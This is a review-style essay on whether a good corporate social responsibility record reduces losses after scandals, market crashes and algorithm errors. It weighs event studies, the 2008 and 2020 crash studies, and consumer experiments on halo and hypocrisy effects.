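Shiu and Yang's event-day model has 1,384 observations, four predictors and an *R*² of 0.041 (they report the adjusted value, 0.038). These figures give an *F* of about 15, but Shiu and Yang print 589.79. An *F* of 15 would still be highly significant, so correcting the printed value would not overturn their conclusion. But the printed *F*, *R*² and sample size cannot all be right, and readers cannot tell which is wrong or whether the error affects the CSR estimates.

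Their best-known finding is that the protection disappears after a second negative event, which they call a "credibility cliff". Their estimates suggest a more gradual decline. Over seven days, the estimated protection after a second event was still three-quarters as large as after the first. It was no longer statistically significant, but the difference between the two estimates is only about a third of its standard error. After later events, the estimates were between a third and a half of the original. The protection may well fade, as both the theory of moral capital and the Bayesian account predict, but these data cannot show that it disappears at the second event.

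Research on Chinese companies also suggests that the protection from CSR declines more slowly with repeated events. In *Reexamination of the insurance-like effect of corporate social responsibility*, Yang, Shiu and Liu (2015) studied 356 negative events at 322 listed companies in 2009 and 2010, using ratings from the Shanghai National Accounting Institute. Both short-term and long-term CSR reduced losses, though most of the results met only the looser standard of statistical significance. The protection was only about 7 to 10 percent weaker for companies with more than one negative event.

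This is not a fully independent check, because two of the authors also wrote the US study and the *F* statistics have the same fault. The *F* statistic for the main model is printed as 412.87, but the other reported figures imply about 3.

Yang and colleagues suggest that recent good conduct helps more in China because state-controlled banks consider CSR when they lend. Investors may then expect a well-rated company to keep getting cheap loans after a scandal. That would protect its share price even if the rating didn't make anyone think the company was more ethical.

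In July 2010 Zijin Mining, China's largest gold producer, had a serious toxic spill. Its share price returned to its earlier level within two weeks, and Yang and colleagues think this was probably because investors saw the company as charitable. But they do not compare its shares with the market or with other gold producers, so the recovery may have had nothing to do with charity.

In *Market penalty, collective punishment, and buffering*, Sun, Lu and colleagues studied environmental violations by listed Chinese companies from 2009 to 2021. Share prices fell after violations, and CSR reduced the fall. As in the US study, long-term CSR helped more than short-term CSR. But CSR still protected companies that committed repeated violations, whereas Shiu and Yang concluded that a good record protects a company only once. The samples differ in country, period and type of event, so both results could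 be right, but Shiu and Yang's conclusion does not hold everywhere.

The damage in China also spread to companies that shared a director with the offender. Sun and colleagues found that CSR reduced these losses too. Presumably investors worried that a director who had overseen one violation might tolerate another elsewhere. If so, a good CSR record could reassure them about a company that had no part in the original violation.

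### Effects over years

An event study ends within days or weeks, before most fines, trials and lost sales. If investors are too lenient at first, the company's shares could fall later, when the costs become clear. In *Washing Away Your Sins?* (2016), Kang, Germann and Grewal looked for effects over a longer period, using data on more than 4,500 companies for up to 19 years. Their model, a vector autoregression, allowed CSR, irresponsible conduct and financial performance to each depend on earlier values of all three.

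This let them test four explanations of the link between CSR and performance at the same time. Companies might do good because they have money to spare, because it is good management that pays off in itself, to make up for past misconduct, or to insure themselves against later misconduct. Kang and colleagues found that CSR tended to improve financial performance. It also often followed irresponsible conduct, consistent with companies trying to make up for it, but it did not offset the financial damage. They found no support for the insurance explanation and no sign that spare money leads to CSR, although Zhao and Murrell had found that good financial results predicted later social performance.

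The penance result qualifies Krüger's finding on offsetting CSR. Investors may welcome a harmful company's attempt to improve, but the improvement does not restore what the company lost through the harm.

The lack of an insurance effect is harder to reconcile with the event studies. The protection may be real but last only a few weeks. It may also be too small to detect in annual data, where a saving of one percent on a bad day is hard to distinguish from everything else that affects a company. In either case, Kang and colleagues' result is stronger evidence against a large, lasting benefit than against a small one in the days after a scandal.

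### How much the protection is worth

The table shows where these studies found protection and where they did not. The effect sizes are not directly comparable because the studies use different time windows and measures of a good record.

| Study | Negative events | Type of good record | Smaller loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godfrey and colleagues | 178 legal or regulatory actions | CSR for society | Yes |
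| | | CSR for trading partners | No |
| Minor and Morgan | 184 recalls | Good deeds only, compared with harm only | Yes, by 2.0 points |
| | | Harm and good deeds, compared with harm only | No |
| Shiu and Yang | 1,384 events of many kinds | Long-term CSR, at twice the industry average | Yes, by about 0.8 points |
| | | Short-term CSR | Unclear |
| Flammer | 47 reports of environmental harm | Each environmental strength | Weak evidence, 0.26 points |
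| Krüger | 83 pieces of news about communities | Community strength | Weak evidence, 3.8 points |
| | 1,459 pieces of news in five other areas | Strength in the same area | No |
| Yang and colleagues | 356 events in China | Short-term and long-term CSR | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | Environmental violations in China | CSR, especially long-term | Yes |
| Kang and colleagues | Irresponsible conduct at more than 4,500 companies | CSR in earlier years | No |

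Seven of the eight studies found some protection, and most of the estimates lie between a quarter of a point and two points. Four of the seven found it only for some kinds of good conduct or some kinds of company. Five of the studies also used KLD's ratings of US companies in overlapping years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Two studies reported, on weak evidence, that good deeds sometimes made the fall larger. Minor and Morgan found this for companies with a record of harm, and Krüger found it for companies with a human rights strength after bad news about communities.

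For a company with a market value of $20 billion, reducing a fall in the share price by one percentage point is worth $200 million. By Godfrey's formula, that justifies a premium of $6 million a year against recalls alone. But companies face other kinds of bad news too, and those in Shiu and Yang's sample had a negative event about once every two and a half years. If a good record saved one point every time, it would be worth nearly $80 million a year, but that assumes the protection survives repeated scandals. Krüger cites anecdotal evidence that large US companies can spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on CSR. Spending on that scale would need a justification other than smaller falls in the share price.

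## Responsible companies in the 2008 and 2020 market crashes

Market crashes and scandals test different claims about CSR, because most companies do nothing to cause a crash. Godfrey argues that good deeds protect a company by making a harmful act look less intentional, but in a crash there is usually no such act. Minor and Morgan would not expect CSR to help either, for the same reason that it does not help after a flood. If responsible companies still lose less when the whole market falls, the reason must be something other than forgiveness.

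Lins, Servaes and Tamayo (2017), in *Social capital, trust, and firm performance*, argue that trust is what helps responsible companies in a crash. Shareholders rely on accounts they cannot check, and staff and suppliers rely on promises that are not in a contract. When people suddenly lose faith in companies in general, investors should pay more for shares in a company that still seems trustworthy. Staff, customers and suppliers should also do more to help a company that has treated them well. The 2008 financial crisis offered a test of this argument because trust in business fell sharply. In surveys by the public relations firm Edelman, it dropped in the US from 58 percent in early 2008 to 38 percent a year later.

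### The financial crisis

Lins and colleagues studied the share prices of 1,673 US companies from August 2008, just before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, to March 2009, when the market reached its lowest point. They left out financial companies, which received a lot of government support, and companies worth less than $250 million. They used KLD ratings from the end of 2006, so that no company could have improved its rating because it saw the crisis coming. Each company's score was its strengths minus its concerns in five areas: community, diversity, employees, the environment and human rights.

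The average share lost 39 percent. Returns for the quarter of companies with the best scores were 4.5 percentage points higher than for the quarter with the worst, after controls for cash, debt, profitability, size, industry and other characteristics. In abnormal returns, the gap was 7.3 points. About 4.8 of those points separated the lowest quarter from the second lowest, and only about 2.5 separated the second lowest from the highest. This looks more like a penalty for a poor record than a reward for an excellent one.

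Lins and colleagues followed monthly returns from 2007 to 2013 and found a link with CSR only during the crisis, which suggests that responsible companies were not simply better investments. They found no link between July 2007 and July 2008, when banks had already become reluctant to lend but trust in business had not yet fallen. This counts against the explanation that highly rated companies did well merely because they could survive a credit squeeze. The benefit of a good rating was also larger for companies headquartered in regions where more people say that others can be trusted, though this difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance for raw returns and is smaller for abnormal returns.

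The researchers repeated the test for October 2001 to March 2003, when frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other companies had damaged trust. KLD rated fewer companies then, so the sample was 412 companies. Those with a positive score returned 7.3 percentage points more than the rest, or 9.5 points more in abnormal returns. Lins, Servaes and Tamayo (2019), in *Social capital, trust, and corporate performance*, describe these gains as even larger than those in 2008. But the link was significant only when the companies were split into two groups, not when the full scale of scores was used.

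Companies with high CSR ratings also had better operating results in 2008. In the two worst quarters, when average sales fell 6.9 percent, a company whose rating was one standard deviation higher had sales growth about 2.6 points better. Its gross margin was 0.6 points wider, and it sold about $14,600 more per employee each quarter. It also raised slightly more debt, though not more equity. When Lins and colleagues controlled for profits, margins and sales, the link between CSR and raw returns fell by about half and was no longer significant, while the link with abnormal returns fell by only a quarter. Part of the gain therefore seems to have come from better operating results rather than from investors' trust. Customers may have stuck with companies they trusted, but the figures would look the same if highly rated companies happened to sell things that people kept buying in a recession.

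This protection may also have been expensive. At the median company, a rating in the top quarter rather than the bottom was associated with about $45 million a year more in selling and administrative costs. If a crisis like 2008 comes once every ten years, then by Godfrey's formula, saving 7 percent of market value justifies spending $45 million a year only if the company is worth more than about $6 billion. A smaller company would need other benefits to justify the cost.

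Lenders seem to have behaved much as shareholders did. *Trust, Social Capital, and the Bond Market Benefits of ESG Performance* (Amiraslani, Lins and colleagues, 2021) found no link between environmental and social ratings and bond spreads, the extra interest a company pays compared with a safe borrower, over 2006 to 2019 as a whole. But during the 2008 crisis, highly rated companies paid lower spreads and could borrow more and for longer. The effect was stronger where lenders had more reason to fear that a company would act against their interests, which is where trust should matter most. This supports the trust explanation, but it comes from the same crisis and largely the same researchers.

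### The dispute over 2020

The S&P 500 fell 34 percent between 19 February and 23 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. Fund managers and sellers of ratings soon said that responsible companies had held up better, and the research firm Morningstar called ESG an "equity vaccine".

Albuquerque, Koskinen and colleagues (2020), in *Resiliency of Environmental and Social Stocks*, consider the 2020 crash a cleaner test than 2008 because its cause lay outside the economy and companies had almost no time to react. The researchers expected loyalty to protect responsible companies, because customers attached to a brand would keep buying and investors who had chosen shares partly for ethical reasons would be slower to sell.

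Albuquerque and colleagues studied 2,171 US companies. From 24 February to 17 March 2020, shares in the 25 percent of companies with the highest environmental and social ratings returned 0.45 percentage points a day more than the others, or 7.2 percentage points in total. For example, the researchers compare two chip makers, Intel, which had a rating of 87 out of 100, and Broadcom, which had 25. Over the first quarter of 2020, Intel's shares fell about 10 percent and Broadcom's 25 percent, but the researchers point out that the two companies also differ in size, profits and debt. After they controlled for such differences, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a return 1.8 percentage points higher over the quarter.

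In *ESG did not immunize stocks during the COVID‐19 crisis*, Demers, Hendrikse and colleagues (2021) reproduced this link with a similarly short list of controls, but it disappeared when they used a longer one. The table shows their main analysis of 1,652 US companies in the first quarter of 2020. Each row keeps the controls from the rows above.

| Controls added | Link between ESG rating and abnormal return |
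|---|---|
| Industry | Positive and significant |
| Measures of market risk | Positive and significant |
| Company size | Less than half as large, not significant |
| Cash, debt, profits, intangible assets and other accounting measures | Not significant |
| Ownership, age, analyst coverage and others | Not significant |

The link between ESG ratings and returns in the 2020 crash disappeared once Demers and colleagues accounted for company size. Larger companies tend to have higher ratings, and their shares also held up better. Cash, low debt and intangible assets, such as research and brands, helped companies too, but the link had disappeared before these factors were added, and it did not return when intangible assets were removed. In the full model, ESG ratings accounted for about 1 percent of the explained variation in returns, compared with 6 percent for intangible assets.

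This does not fully settle the matter, because Albuquerque and colleagues also controlled for size, cash, debt and industry in their quarterly comparison and still found an effect. Demers and colleagues included more measures of how a share usually moves with the market and with particular types of share. The 7.2-point estimate is more open to doubt because it comes from a model that removes each company's usual return, but not the tendency of some kinds of company, such as large ones, to fall less in a crash.

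The two teams may also be partly measuring the same thing. Albuquerque and colleagues found that the effect of a good rating was twice as large at companies that advertised heavily. Demers and colleagues estimated intangible assets from past research spending and a third of selling and administrative costs, which normally include advertising. A well-known brand could therefore appear in the first study as customer loyalty to a responsible company and in the second as an intangible asset.

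In *Does CSR matter in times of crisis?*, Bae, El Ghoul and colleagues (2021) agree with Demers and colleagues. Using two sets of ratings for 1,750 US companies, they found no evidence that CSR affected returns during the crash. Companies whose chief executives had publicly committed them to protecting stakeholders before the pandemic, as members of the Business Roundtable, did no better than others. The results in an earlier draft, *CSR in Times of Crisis*, were mixed and depended on which firm supplied the ratings.

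Companies with high ESG ratings did significantly worse than others when the market recovered in the second quarter of 2020, according to *ESG Didn't Immunize Stocks Against the Covid-19 Market Crash* (Demers, 2020), a summary of an earlier version of the work. The published article finds no significant effect over the whole of 2020. A smaller fall followed by a smaller recovery makes a share steadier, but it does not compensate the owner for a loss as insurance would.

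Studies from other countries also produced conflicting results. Tian, Wang and Wei (2022), in *Does CSR performance improve corporate immunity to the COVID-19 pandemic?*, found that shares in Chinese companies with more CSR fell further. Lee and Lu (2021), in *The Impact of COVID-19 on the Stock Price of Socially Responsible Enterprises*, found that shares in responsible Taiwanese companies fell less and recovered faster.

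Studies with larger international samples also disagree. *Corporate Immunity to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) covers more than 6,000 companies in 56 economies and reports smaller share-price falls for those with more CSR, more cash or less debt. Netspar's *Did socially responsible stocks perform better during the COVID-19 crisis?* describes a study of 6,000 stocks in 45 countries by Gianfrate, Kievid and van Dijk, who found little sign of protection outside North America.

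Poursoleyman, Mansourfar and colleagues (2023) support the insurance view in *Did Corporate Social Responsibility Vaccinate Corporations Against COVID‑19?*. They studied 5,410 companies in 24 countries from 2010 to 2021 and found that CSR was more strongly linked to company value during the pandemic, especially at the highest-rated companies. However, they measured Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets, rather than returns during the crash. Investors may have come to value responsible companies more during the pandemic even if those companies' shares fell as far as others in March 2020. More than half of the companies were American, so the sample is less international than the number of countries suggests.

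### Whether the 2008 result survives

The controls that removed the 2020 effect weaken the 2008 result less. Lins and colleagues had already controlled for size, cash, debt, industry and market risk. They also let returns differ by company size in each month, which addresses the weakness in the 7.2-point estimate for 2020. Demers and colleagues reproduced the 2008 link.

Some of the apparent benefit of CSR in 2008 could have come from strong brands. The main controls in the 2008 study did not include intangible assets such as brands, and highly rated companies had higher selling and administrative costs, part of which Demers and colleagues count as investment in intangible assets.

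Berkman, Li and Lu (2021) offer a more direct challenge in *Trust and the value of CSR during the global financial crisis*. They grouped similar US companies into portfolios with high and low ratings and compared their returns month by month. This test is stricter because the same news moves many shares at once in a crash, so 1,673 companies do not provide 1,673 independent pieces of evidence. Highly rated companies did no better once Berkman and colleagues controlled for industry. The advantage also disappeared when they gave larger companies more weight, which suggests that it depended on smaller ones. They found no advantage in Japan either.

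The size of the effect varied with the method even in the original study. In the main monthly model, a CSR score one standard deviation higher was associated with a return 0.77 percentage points higher per month during the crisis. But a portfolio that bought the top quarter of companies by CSR score and bet against the bottom quarter earned only 0.74 percentage points a month, although the scores of those two groups differ by much more than one standard deviation.

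Buchanan, Cao and Chen, in *Corporate social responsibility, firm value, and influential institutional ownership*, found that responsible companies had higher values than others before the 2008 crisis but lost more value during it. This may be because investors had already paid extra for these companies' good reputations, so their values had further to fall.

Lins and colleagues could reply that 2020 did not test their theory. The virus gave people little reason to doubt companies' honesty, so investors may not have been looking for trust. That is reasonable, but the theory then depends on 2008 and the less certain result from the Enron period. An earlier analysis by Demers and colleagues also shows that the 2008 pattern carries over poorly to 2020. They fitted a model to the best and worst performers of 2008 and used it to predict those of early 2020. The model did little better than chance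 with ESG ratings alone, but predicted well with accounting and market data.

Newer research gives little reason to expect a general benefit. Alves, Krueger and van Dijk (2025), in *Drawing Up the Bill*, examined more than 16,000 stocks in 48 countries from 2001 to 2020, using ESG ratings from seven providers. They found almost no link between ratings and returns, since a rating one standard deviation higher generally changed returns by less than one percentage point a year. They accept that ratings could still matter in particular periods, but warn that researchers who test enough periods and countries will find some effects by chance.

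Morningstar's *In Periods Including Market Stress, ESG Provides Protection, Sustainalytics Study Shows* is more favourable. It covers January 2019 to April 2025 and links a five-point improvement in a company's ESG risk score to extra returns of about one percentage point a year. Morningstar, which sells these scores, calls the effect relatively small.

### A crisis of trust and a company's own scandal

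If Lins and colleagues are right, trustworthy companies gained in 2008 because people had begun to doubt companies in general. After a scandal, the company itself has lost some of the trust that would have protected it in a crash, so the gain of four to seven points in 2008 doesn't show how much a good record saves a company that has caused harm.

The crash evidence is more relevant to a company hurt by someone else's scandal than by its own. After Enron, investors had reason to doubt the accounts of honest companies too, and a series of accidents in one industry could raise similar doubts about every company in it. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in China, where CSR reduced the losses of companies that merely shared a director with a polluter.

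The findings on sales and productivity might also apply to a company that is at fault for its crisis, depending on why people stood by it. An employee who works harder in a recession out of gratitude for years of good treatment may do the same after an accident. One who works harder because she believes what her employer tells her has less reason to continue if the accident exposes a lie. Both employees behave the same way in a crash, so sales figures from 2008 cannot show which kind of loyalty a company had earned.

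## Experiments on how people judge a company with a good record

Companies with good CSR ratings differ from others in more than conduct. Much of their apparent advantage in the 2020 crash, for instance, disappeared once Demers and colleagues accounted for their larger size. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning the company's history at random.

Suppose a researcher asks 300 people to read about an electric heater that caught fire. A coin toss decides whether each person first reads that the manufacturer has a good record. The two groups will be about equally old, rich and suspicious of business, and they judge the same fire. If the people who read about the good record blame the manufacturer less, by more than chance would explain, then reading about the record caused the difference.

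The fire is also the same for every participant, so differences in blame cannot come from differences in harm. But the researcher decides how bad the accident is, and a good record that reduces blame for a burnt carpet may not reduce it for a death.

Many of the experiments concern consumers. Valor, Antonetti and Zasuwa reviewed 197 studies of how consumers react to corporate misconduct. Consumers' answers are weaker evidence about investors, regulators or juries, who have more information and different things at stake.

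### From the cause of an accident to the decision to buy

*Corporate Social Responsibility and Consumers' Attributions and Brand Evaluations in a Product–Harm Crisis* (Klein and Dawar, 2004) studied how a company's record affects the way consumers explain a dangerous product. It drew on attribution theory, which deals with how people decide what caused an event. Three judgements matter most: whether the cause lay inside or outside the company (location), whether the problem is lasting or a one-off (stability), and whether the company could have prevented it (controllability).

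The evidence about Mattel's lead-paint recalls left room for doubt about whether the cause lay inside the company, whether Mattel could have prevented it, and whether the problem would last. The bad paint came from outside the company, but Mattel had chosen its contractors and could have checked where they bought their paint. A contractor's long service suggested that the problem was a one-off, but Mattel had also issued many earlier recalls, which pointed to a lasting problem. Someone who already thought well of Mattel could settle each of these doubts in its favour.

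In this account, a good record affects sales through a chain:

CSR record → judged cause → blame → opinion of the brand → intention to buy.

Klein and Dawar found that consumers blamed a brand more when they thought the problem was lasting. A good CSR record led to better opinions of the brand and stronger intentions to buy than a bad record did, though this may hold only for consumers who care about CSR. Assiouras, Ozgen and Skourtis (2013), in *The impact of corporate social responsibility in food industry in product‐harm crises*, also found that people thought better of a company with a good record than of one with a bad record. But this gap could come entirely from a penalty for the bad record, as it could in the studies of CSR ratings. Researchers can settle this by adding a group that reads nothing about the company's record.

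The later links in the chain have weaker support than the first. According to *The Antecedents and Consequences of Defensive Attributions in Product-Harm Crises* (2010), people who see the harm as more severe tend to blame the company more. Those who blame it more think worse of the brand and are less inclined to buy or recommend it. But researchers can assign only the company's record at random, not how much people blame the company. Someone who dislikes a brand for other reasons may both blame it more and avoid buying it, even if the blame has no effect on the buying.

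Effects also shrink as they pass through intermediate steps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good record lowers blame by half a standard deviation, and that each standard deviation of blame lowers the intention to buy by 0.4 standard deviations. The record would then raise the intention to buy by only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 standard deviations. This is why a record could clearly affect what people think of a company but hardly affect its sales.

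### A company that raises its prices in a pandemic

Arroyos-Calvera and Powdthavee (2022), in *Reputation as Insurance*, included a group that read nothing about the company's record. They recruited 1,693 adults in the UK and the US, paid them £0.50 each, and showed them a short story about Pharmaio, an invented drug company. In the story, Pharmaio raised the price of its hand sanitiser from $2 to $4.50 during the COVID-19 pandemic. Half of the participants read that it did so to profit from a surge in demand, and the others read that it needed to protect its revenue after paying to make its buildings comply with safety rules.

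Before the story, some participants read that Pharmaio respected human rights, treated its staff well, gave study grants and was reducing its already low emissions. Others read about poor working conditions at its foreign suppliers and hazardous chemicals in its supply chain. A third group read no description. Everyone then rated the price rise from −3 (extremely unfair) to +3 (extremely fair).

| Reason for the price rise | Bad CSR record | No description | Good CSR record |
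|---|---:|---:|---:|
| To profit from demand | −2.01 | −2.08 | −1.58 |
| To protect against losses | −1.01 | −0.45 | +0.12 |

A good record made profiteering seem 0.5 points less unfair. That is a little over a third of a standard deviation and more than three times the standard error. An experiment needs about 115 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect this large, whereas a study of recalls could need thousands of cases to detect a plausible effect on share prices. Arroyos-Calvera and Powdthavee describe the result as a 24 percent reduction in the negative reaction, but that percentage depends on where zero is on the scale. In one place they give the average for the group with no description as −2.01, which would make the effect slightly smaller. With either figure, people still thought the price rise was clearly unfair.

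It is less clear that this protection works as insurance, which should help mainly when something goes wrong. A good record also improved ratings of the more defensible price rise, in which the company was covering its costs, by 0.57 points, at least as much as it improved ratings of profiteering. The simplest explanation is a halo effect, in which a good impression of someone in one respect improves people's opinion of them in others. A company with a halo is better off than other companies after a scandal, but it was also better off before, and it may lose just as much as they do.

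A bad record made the defensible price rise seem less fair but did not make profiteering seem any worse. One possible reason is that ratings of profiteering were already near the bottom of the scale. Another is that participants saw the "bad" company's record as mixed. Its description also began with a commitment to human rights and the environment, and it too sponsored local charities.

Arroyos-Calvera and Powdthavee also tested the effect of the reputation of Pharmaio's chief executive, Alex. Some participants read that she was honest, kind to her friends and family, and generous to nearly everyone she met. The next table shows how three of the descriptions changed the chance that a participant gave the most negative answer about the profiteering company. The changes are in percentage points, compared with participants who read no description.

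| Most negative answer | Good CSR record | Good chief executive | Bad CSR record |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Price rise completely unfair | −16 | −20 | −2 (not significant) |
| Very unlikely to buy | −12 | −18 | +11 |
| Very unlikely to work there | −23 | −36 | +13 |
| Very unlikely to invest | −11 | −16 | +5 (not significant) |

Alex's private kindness protected the company at least as well as its CSR did. This result fits poorly with the view that people use a good record as evidence about the act in question, since being kind to friends is poor evidence about how someone will price hand sanitiser. It also fits poorly with Godfrey's idea that good deeds make a harmful act look less intentional, because the story stated that the company raised the price to increase profits. The experiment does not test Minor and Morgan's account, because the price increase was deliberate and their account concerns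 accidents, where people must guess how careful a company was.

The results on working for the company need particular caution because the description of the good record mentioned that Pharmaio did well in a "Best Workplace" survey. Participants who wanted to work there may just have wanted a good job. The good record reduced strong reluctance more than it created enthusiasm, and it raised the share of people very likely to buy the sanitiser by only about one percentage point.

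The participants gave these answers without spending any money or having to choose between a $4.50 bottle from Pharmaio and a cheaper one. Research on CSR in general gives some reason to doubt that opinions carry over fully to purchases. Coelho do Vale, Verga Matos and de Almeida (2025), in *Meta-Analysis on the impact of Corporate Social Responsibility Initiatives on Consumer Attitudes*, combined 744 estimates from 165 articles and found an average correlation of 0.38 between CSR and favourable consumer responses. But the strength of the link varied with the type of response, and they warn that CSR does not always bring the results companies expect.

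Arroyos-Calvera and Powdthavee suggest that companies publicise their good reputation during a boom, so that they can raise prices in the next downturn without too much backlash.

### How firmly people believe in the record

Participants in these experiments usually learn about a company's record minutes before its misconduct. Real customers may never have heard of the record, and Coelho do Vale and colleagues note that awareness of CSR can be low. If a good record improves opinions by 0.5 points among customers who know about it, and only one in five do, the average improvement across all customers is 0.1 points.

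A company can try to solve this problem by mentioning its good deeds after the bad news breaks. *Too Good to be True!* (Vanhamme and Grobben, 2009) found that such claims worked better for companies with a long history of CSR than for those with a short one, and that consumers' scepticism explained the difference. This agrees with Shiu and Yang's seven-day results on share prices. But this comparison does not by itself show that a company with a long history should mention it rather than say nothing.

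How sure people are of their opinion of a company also matters. The Institute for Public Relations summarises an experiment on people who thought well of a company before a crisis. Those who were certain of their good opinion argued against the bad news, and their opinion fell less. Among those who were unsure, a good opinion backfired, because they saw the crisis as a direct breach of their expectations.

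This could mean that experiments with invented companies understate the protection that a real reputation gives. Someone who has bought a company's products for 20 years may be very certain about it, but nobody can be after reading one paragraph. Still, Pharmaio gained from its good record even though every participant had only just heard of it, so certainty is not always necessary. Perhaps participants readily accepted a paragraph from the researchers as fact. They would have more reason to doubt it in a company's advertisement.

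The halo from a company's good conduct can make even serious harm seem less bad. UConn Today's *When Navigating a Timeline Full of Crises* describes an experiment with 406 participants recruited online. Some read that a company had distributed COVID vaccines to under-served communities, some that groundwater around one of its sites was contaminated, and some neither. All then read that the company had spent decades selling baby powder with cancer-causing ingredients. The researchers concluded that the halo made the crisis seem less offensive. They also measured opinions of the company before participants read about the baby powder, which makes it possible to tell whether a company lost less goodwill or started with more.

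### Ambiguous and blatant wrongs

The misconduct in these stories ranges from a defensible price rise to decades of selling a dangerous product, so a good record probably doesn't always have the same effect. Effron and Monin varied how clear the wrong was and whether the earlier good deeds were in the same domain as the wrong. Their pilot study found that good deeds made participants more forgiving, and their two further studies had the following results.

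| | Good deeds in the same domain | Good deeds in a different domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wrong | Excused, because the act itself looked less bad | Excused, though the act looked no better |
| Blatant wrong | Not excused, because the person looked hypocritical | Excused |

Good deeds related to the wrong therefore seem to serve as moral credentials, and unrelated ones as credits. A credential supports an innocent reading of what the company did, which is not possible when the wrong is blatant.

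The Pharmaio results fit this pattern. Raising a price to profit from a pandemic is a fairly blatant wrong, and the company's good deeds mostly concerned the environment, education and human rights rather than pricing. Effron and Monin would expect some leniency in such a case. The experiment on certainty fits less well, because a good opinion protected a company more when it concerned the same area as the crisis, for example when people admired the company's products and a product then failed. The two findings conflict unless participants could still believe that the failure was not really the company's fault.

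The table implies that a chemical company that cared only about leniency, and expected its managers to be caught ignoring safety warnings, would do better with a record of supporting hospitals than with a record of promoting safety. Real safety work would make an accident less likely, but the experiment can't measure that benefit because the wrongdoing always happens in it.

Effron and Monin studied how observers judge individuals, however, and people may not treat a company as one person. The manager who ignored the warnings is probably not the one who approved the gift to the hospital, so an observer could admire the company's generosity and still want the manager punished. The participants were also bystanders. The people who sue a company are those it has injured, and they may be much less impressed by its good deeds.

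### When an algorithm makes the mistake

*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) compared how consumers react to a brand after a harmful error by an algorithm and after one by a person. Across eight experiments, consumers reacted less negatively to the brand when an algorithm was at fault, because they held the algorithm less responsible for the harm. They saw it as having less of a mind than a person, and in particular less agency, meaning the ability to plan and act.

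This leniency does not depend on the company's past conduct, and it weakens as the algorithm becomes more like a person. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that consumers were less forgiving when the algorithm had human characteristics or used machine learning, and when its task was subjective or involved interacting with people. A machine-learning chatbot with a name and a personality that gives relationship advice would meet all four conditions.

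AI developers whose main product is a chatbot should therefore expect less of this leniency than a bank whose software miscalculates interest. Srinivasan made a similar point about named assistants such as Apple's Siri. In Brooks's *Sorry, Siri*, she advises companies that give a program a personality to be more vigilant about errors and to plan for the damage. But the experiments were done before ChatGPT, when few people had held a long conversation with a machine. Familiarity could since have changed how much of a mind people see in such systems.

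In *When Algorithms Go Bad*, a summary for marketers, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi report that consumers responded less negatively to an algorithm's error if the company used technology to supervise the algorithm. They advise companies to publicise such supervision. Srinivasan told Brooks that a company that relies on human supervisors might be wiser not to publicise it. Perhaps a human supervisor gives people someone to blame. The supervision that reassures consumers does not necessarily catch more errors.

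These experiments varied who or what made the mistake, the kind of algorithm and task, and the supervision. They do not show whether a developer's safety record would reduce blame for a failure.

If people hardly blame a company for an algorithm's mistake, a good record can't reduce that blame by much. A good record would then matter most for human-like systems, which attract more blame. To test this, a researcher could describe the same failure to all participants and vary both the developer's record and how human the system seems.

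## When a good reputation makes the damage worse

Most of the evidence so far suggests that a good record helps a company a little or makes no difference, but some studies have found that admired organisations lose more than others when something goes wrong. Some of these organisations were known for the quality of their products or results, and others for their virtue. People may stop paying extra for quality they now doubt, or they may punish a company for pretending to be more virtuous than it is.

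### Losing a reputation for quality

Rhee and Haunschild found in *The Liability of Good Reputation* that US carmakers admired for quality lost more market share after recalls between 1975 and 1999 than less admired ones. Zavyalova and colleagues describe this result as an effect of severe recalls.

Buyers can cause such a loss without being angry. Suppose, for illustration, that they will pay $2,000 more for a car from a maker they think unusually reliable. If a recall halves their confidence, they will pay only $1,000 more, and some will buy a different car. A maker with an ordinary reputation has no such premium to lose.

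Rhee and Haunschild also found that recalls did less damage when few competitors had an equally good reputation. Buyers who wanted a car of that standard presumably had few alternatives. Specialised carmakers also lost less market share. The loss therefore depends partly on how easily buyers can switch, so it is an imperfect measure of how harshly they judge a company.

Other research on quality is mixed. *Firm/product reputation and new-product recalls* reports that a company's good reputation can become a liability after a recall, but the product's own reputation can soften the market's response when the product is new. Pfarrer, Pollock and Rindova (2010), in *A Tale of Two Assets*, found that highly regarded companies lost less than others when their earnings fell short of expectations. Investors may have been lenient because one disappointing set of results is weak evidence against a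 long record. A severe recall is stronger evidence that a carmaker's quality has slipped.

### The hypocrisy penalty

A reputation for virtue can backfire because people dislike hypocrisy. Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) found that people thought a company more hypocritical when it made statements about its social responsibility before contradictory conduct came to light than when it made them afterwards. A statement made afterwards may look like a promise to improve. This comparison doesn't show whether the company would have done better to say nothing.

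In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) tested the theory that people dislike hypocrites because they send a false signal by condemning acts they commit themselves. In one experiment, 619 people read about possible wrongdoing, such as a student cheating in a chemistry exam. Readers thought better of a character who condemned the wrongdoing, but only if they did not know how that character behaved (Association for Psychological Science, *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*). In another experiment, participants thought worse of someone who illegally downloaded music if he had condemned the practice than if he had simply lied about doing it.

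The best evidence for this explanation comes from "honest hypocrites", who condemn an act but admit that they sometimes do it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing without condemning it. Admitting to a different, equally serious wrong did not help, since it left the false impression that they avoided the act they condemned.

If people judge companies in the same way, a company that criticises careless competitors takes a bigger risk than one that only describes its own precautions. It could reduce the risk by admitting its own failures before someone else exposes them.

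*Corporate Social Hypocrisy and Firm Sales* (2019) combines two experiments with ten years of data on 3,308 firms, and concludes that consumers buy less from companies that falsely claim to be responsible. Some companies seem to expect a penalty. In *Corporate Social (Ir)responsibility and Corporate Hypocrisy*, Chen, Hang and colleagues describe research by Carlos and Lewis on companies that kept quiet about belonging to the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a prominent environmental certification, to avoid looking hypocritical. That threat was greater for companies that already had a strong reputation in the area the certification covered.

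### Does a record backfire in its own domain?

Many of these findings fit the same-domain hypothesis, which is that a good record in one domain protects a company when it does wrong in another, but backfires when it does wrong in the same one. The idea comes largely from Effron and Monin, who studied how people judge individuals.

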